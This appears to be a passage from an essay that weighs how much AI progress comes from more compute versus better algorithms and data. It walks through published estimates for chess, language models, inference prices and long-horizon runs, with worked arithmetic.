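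One reader of the Econlib essay went further and argued that scaling at the recent rate appears feasible through 2030 and may produce AI that matches human experts at any work they can do remotely. This may be true, but the claim depends on Epoch AI's projections and on what current models can already do. Sutton's essay gives it very little support. Sutton believes that some other method will have to replace language models. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply after human-level AI arrived, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that what held for the past 70 years need not hold for the next 70.

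## How much of AI progress comes from computing

AI models improve mainly because developers train them with more compute each year and also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The charge that AI progress is "just throwing compute at the problem" implies that algorithmic progress hardly matters. The main published estimates all contradict this, but their figures for compute's share of progress range from less than a third to more than three-quarters.

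### Effective compute

If a new training method needs only a third as much compute as the old one, a company that adopts it will do as well as if it had kept the old method and tripled its compute. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply and that neither is negligible. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image recognizer from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019.

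If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Researchers divide the credit by using logarithms, because the logarithms of the two factors add up to the logarithm of the total. Compute's share is

ln 5 / ln 15 = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59 percent

This is also compute's share of the improvement in performance, as long as each doubling of effective compute improves performance by the same amount.

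### Chess, weather and oil wells

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from five fields to compare programs' performance with the computing power they used. Within each field, every tenfold increase in computing power went with roughly the same improvement in performance.

| Field | Improvement with ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points |
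| Go | 246 rating points |
| Weather | three-day forecasts better by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale |
| Oil exploration (BP) | drilling success rate up 43 percentage points |

The chess figure fits Ken Thompson's experiments with the computer Belle. If searching one half-move deeper takes about six times the computation and adds 200 rating points, ten times the computation should add about 257 points.

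Computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance, depending on the field. For chess programs from 1957 to 2019 it accounted for 88 percent, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12 percent to things like better algorithms. That probably understates the role of algorithms, because programmers improved their methods in the same years that computers got faster, so a comparison with computing power alone attributes much of their work to hardware. Thompson and colleagues also mention a test in which a modern chess program, limited to an ordinary 100 MHz processor from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to reach that level three years later.

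### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied 230 models, most from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its date. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about three each year, or about 22,000 over the whole period. The compute used for training grew about ten-million-fold, which makes its share of the combined gain about 62 percent on a logarithmic scale. The transformer alone accounted for about a fifth of the algorithmic gains, or nearly two years of progress.

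The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the study, calls this assumption "clearly false". If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower, which Ho admits may be "quite a devastating rebuttal".

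Later work confirms that laboratories differ in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft uses it 60.5 times as efficiently. The amount of compute varied even more, with models at the 95th percentile of their sample using 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th.

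Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability score for each model and then fitted

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* measures how much compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same methods, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

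The result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models gave a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold efficiency gain per year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A lower *k* means that compute helps less, so better software has to explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50 times a year. By their central figures, leading models gained 0.55 points a year, and better software alone would have added about 0.3, which leaves about 45 percent for compute.

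The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It takes the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score, and measures how quickly that record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold, with results for individual scores ranging from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. One reader took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable. The author replied that it only ruled out confidence in an exact number, and gave a personal estimate of 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

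This table shows compute's share under each estimate if compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 47% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 37% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 28% |

MIRI's figures are the least suitable for this calculation because they measure how fast others catch up with the leaders, which is often easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute Google used to train BERT. Part of the apparent efficiency gain in catching up therefore comes from compute that other developers used earlier.

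Estimates based on practical tasks fall in the middle of the table. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in this length and compute for the rest, but treats any share for algorithms from 31 to 71 percent as possible.

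### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Ho's best guess is that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, but he finds it hard to see where so much improvement could come from. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing improvements by training small transformers with and without the best-known improvements of recent years. Most of these gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Everything they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a combined gain of a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes,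 the total came to about 76, far below 22,000.

They then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. Extending these trends to about 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction, which trained models on more text for their size, accounted for another 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

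An example with invented numbers shows how a new method's advantage can grow with compute. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as *C*^(−0.08) with an old method and *C*^(−0.10) with a new one, where *C* is compute. To match the new method, the old one needs compute proportional to the 1.25th power of what the new one uses. Each tenfold increase in the new method's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. An eightfold advantage in a small experiment grows to about 450-fold after seven tenfold increases.

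The credit can therefore be divided in more than one way. The new method supplied a factor of 8 when measured in the small experiment, which is 9 percent of the total growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. It supplied a factor of 450, or 27 percent, when measured at the final scale. Both calculations are correct. The difference between them, a factor of 56, required both the idea and the compute to use it, so critics are wrong to credit it to brute force alone, and defenders are wrong to credit it to insight alone.

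Measured progress can continue even after people stop inventing new methods. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

These results are extrapolated from networks of at most 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3 has, and few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the gap between the scaling trends a quarter larger or smaller. The total gain they estimated works out to a factor of about 2.1 a year, which would raise compute's share of progress to 68 percent.

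### Data as a third ingredient

Researchers usually count any improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of this progress, though he thinks new algorithms have recently started to matter more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author, Han, tested this by training small models with different combinations of methods and text from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the oldest text with the newest had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, compared with 3.7 times for methods. Together, the two improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold in six years. At that rate, compute's share of progress would be 78 percent, the highest figure here.

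Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on methods was unimportant. Much of that work kept large training runs from failing or made them fast enough to finish, and a small experiment can't measure that. Better filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text too. Their test covered ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, and left out the text that developers generate with other models.

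Ho points out that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods cannot explain this, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. Progress from better data does not obviously fit the brute-force objection, since collecting and filtering text takes a lot of human work but may not teach anyone much about intelligence.

### Discovery also needs compute

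Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. For example, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been wasted effort because the model was so weak. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago group reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

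This supports Moravec's old complaint that researchers with slow machines cannot try enough ideas. But some discoveries don't need the largest machines. DeepMind found the Chinchilla recipe mostly by training hundreds of smaller models, and researchers can use little compute to test many ways of filtering text.

Nobody has measured well how much AI progress depends on compute. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how well research labor and compute can replace each other range from not at all to fairly well. This matters for forecasts that AI programs will soon do AI research and speed up progress without more hardware. In Tadepalli's model, such an acceleration takes off in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, and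 existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

### Cheaper answers, more expensive records

The cost claim depends on whether a buyer wants last year's performance or this year's record. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined test scores with the prices companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profits low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left about a threefold improvement a year.

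This resembles the threefold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found, but their figure is for training models rather than running them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the estimate for running models and attributes most of the gain to distillation. If that is right, cheap answers also depend on first training expensive models.

Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Suppose a test costs $1,000 to run on today's best model. If the price of matching that model's score falls fivefold a year, it will be $40 in two years. Running the test on the record holder at that time will cost between $9,000 and $324,000 if costs keep rising at the rates above. The total cost may rise even as the price per token falls, because the newest models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning.

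Some of the progress on tests comes from spending more per answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that scores improved about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming. Their estimate for science comes from models that offered the best score for their price. Among the seven models that set record scores, adjusting for cost made no difference, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of higher spending from the passage of time.

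Toby Ord complains that each equal improvement from scaling takes a multiple of the previous compute. This holds in all five fields studied by Thompson and colleagues, who expect progress to become too expensive as hardware improves more slowly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues use an estimate that hardware for a given amount of computing gets about 30 percent cheaper each year. At that rate, a company would have to wait about six and a half years to get ten times the compute for the same money. A company that increases its compute fivefold each year has to multiply its spending by about 3.5 each year.

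But a gain that is small relative to the added compute can still be worth a lot of money. If BP drilled 100 wells with ten times the compute, the trend predicts 43 more successes. An onshore well costs $4.9 million to $8.3 million, so the company would avoid spending $211 million to $357 million on dry wells. BP could not repeat this gain for long, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent and oil gets harder to find each year as companies use up the easy sites. Ord's arithmetic shows that costs will rise steeply, but a buyer also has to know what the next improvement is worth. Some companies reportedly decided that the improvement from very large training runs was worth too little, though Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale up pre-training isn't over.

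### Longer runs

Developers can also use compute by letting a model work on one problem for hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, where a model can test its work and keep improving it. Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 as the models worked two and a half to three times as long. But the share of models still making progress on a typical task fell from 83 percent in the first period to 48 percent in the last.

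The average therefore doesn't show that a growing number of runs have stalled. Early scores are a poor guide to which runs will stall, because models with similar early scores can improve at very different rates. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores and then diverged. Zheng and colleagues designed a rule that stops a run when its progress so far suggests that further gains won't justify continuing. On recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by only 2 to 3 percent.
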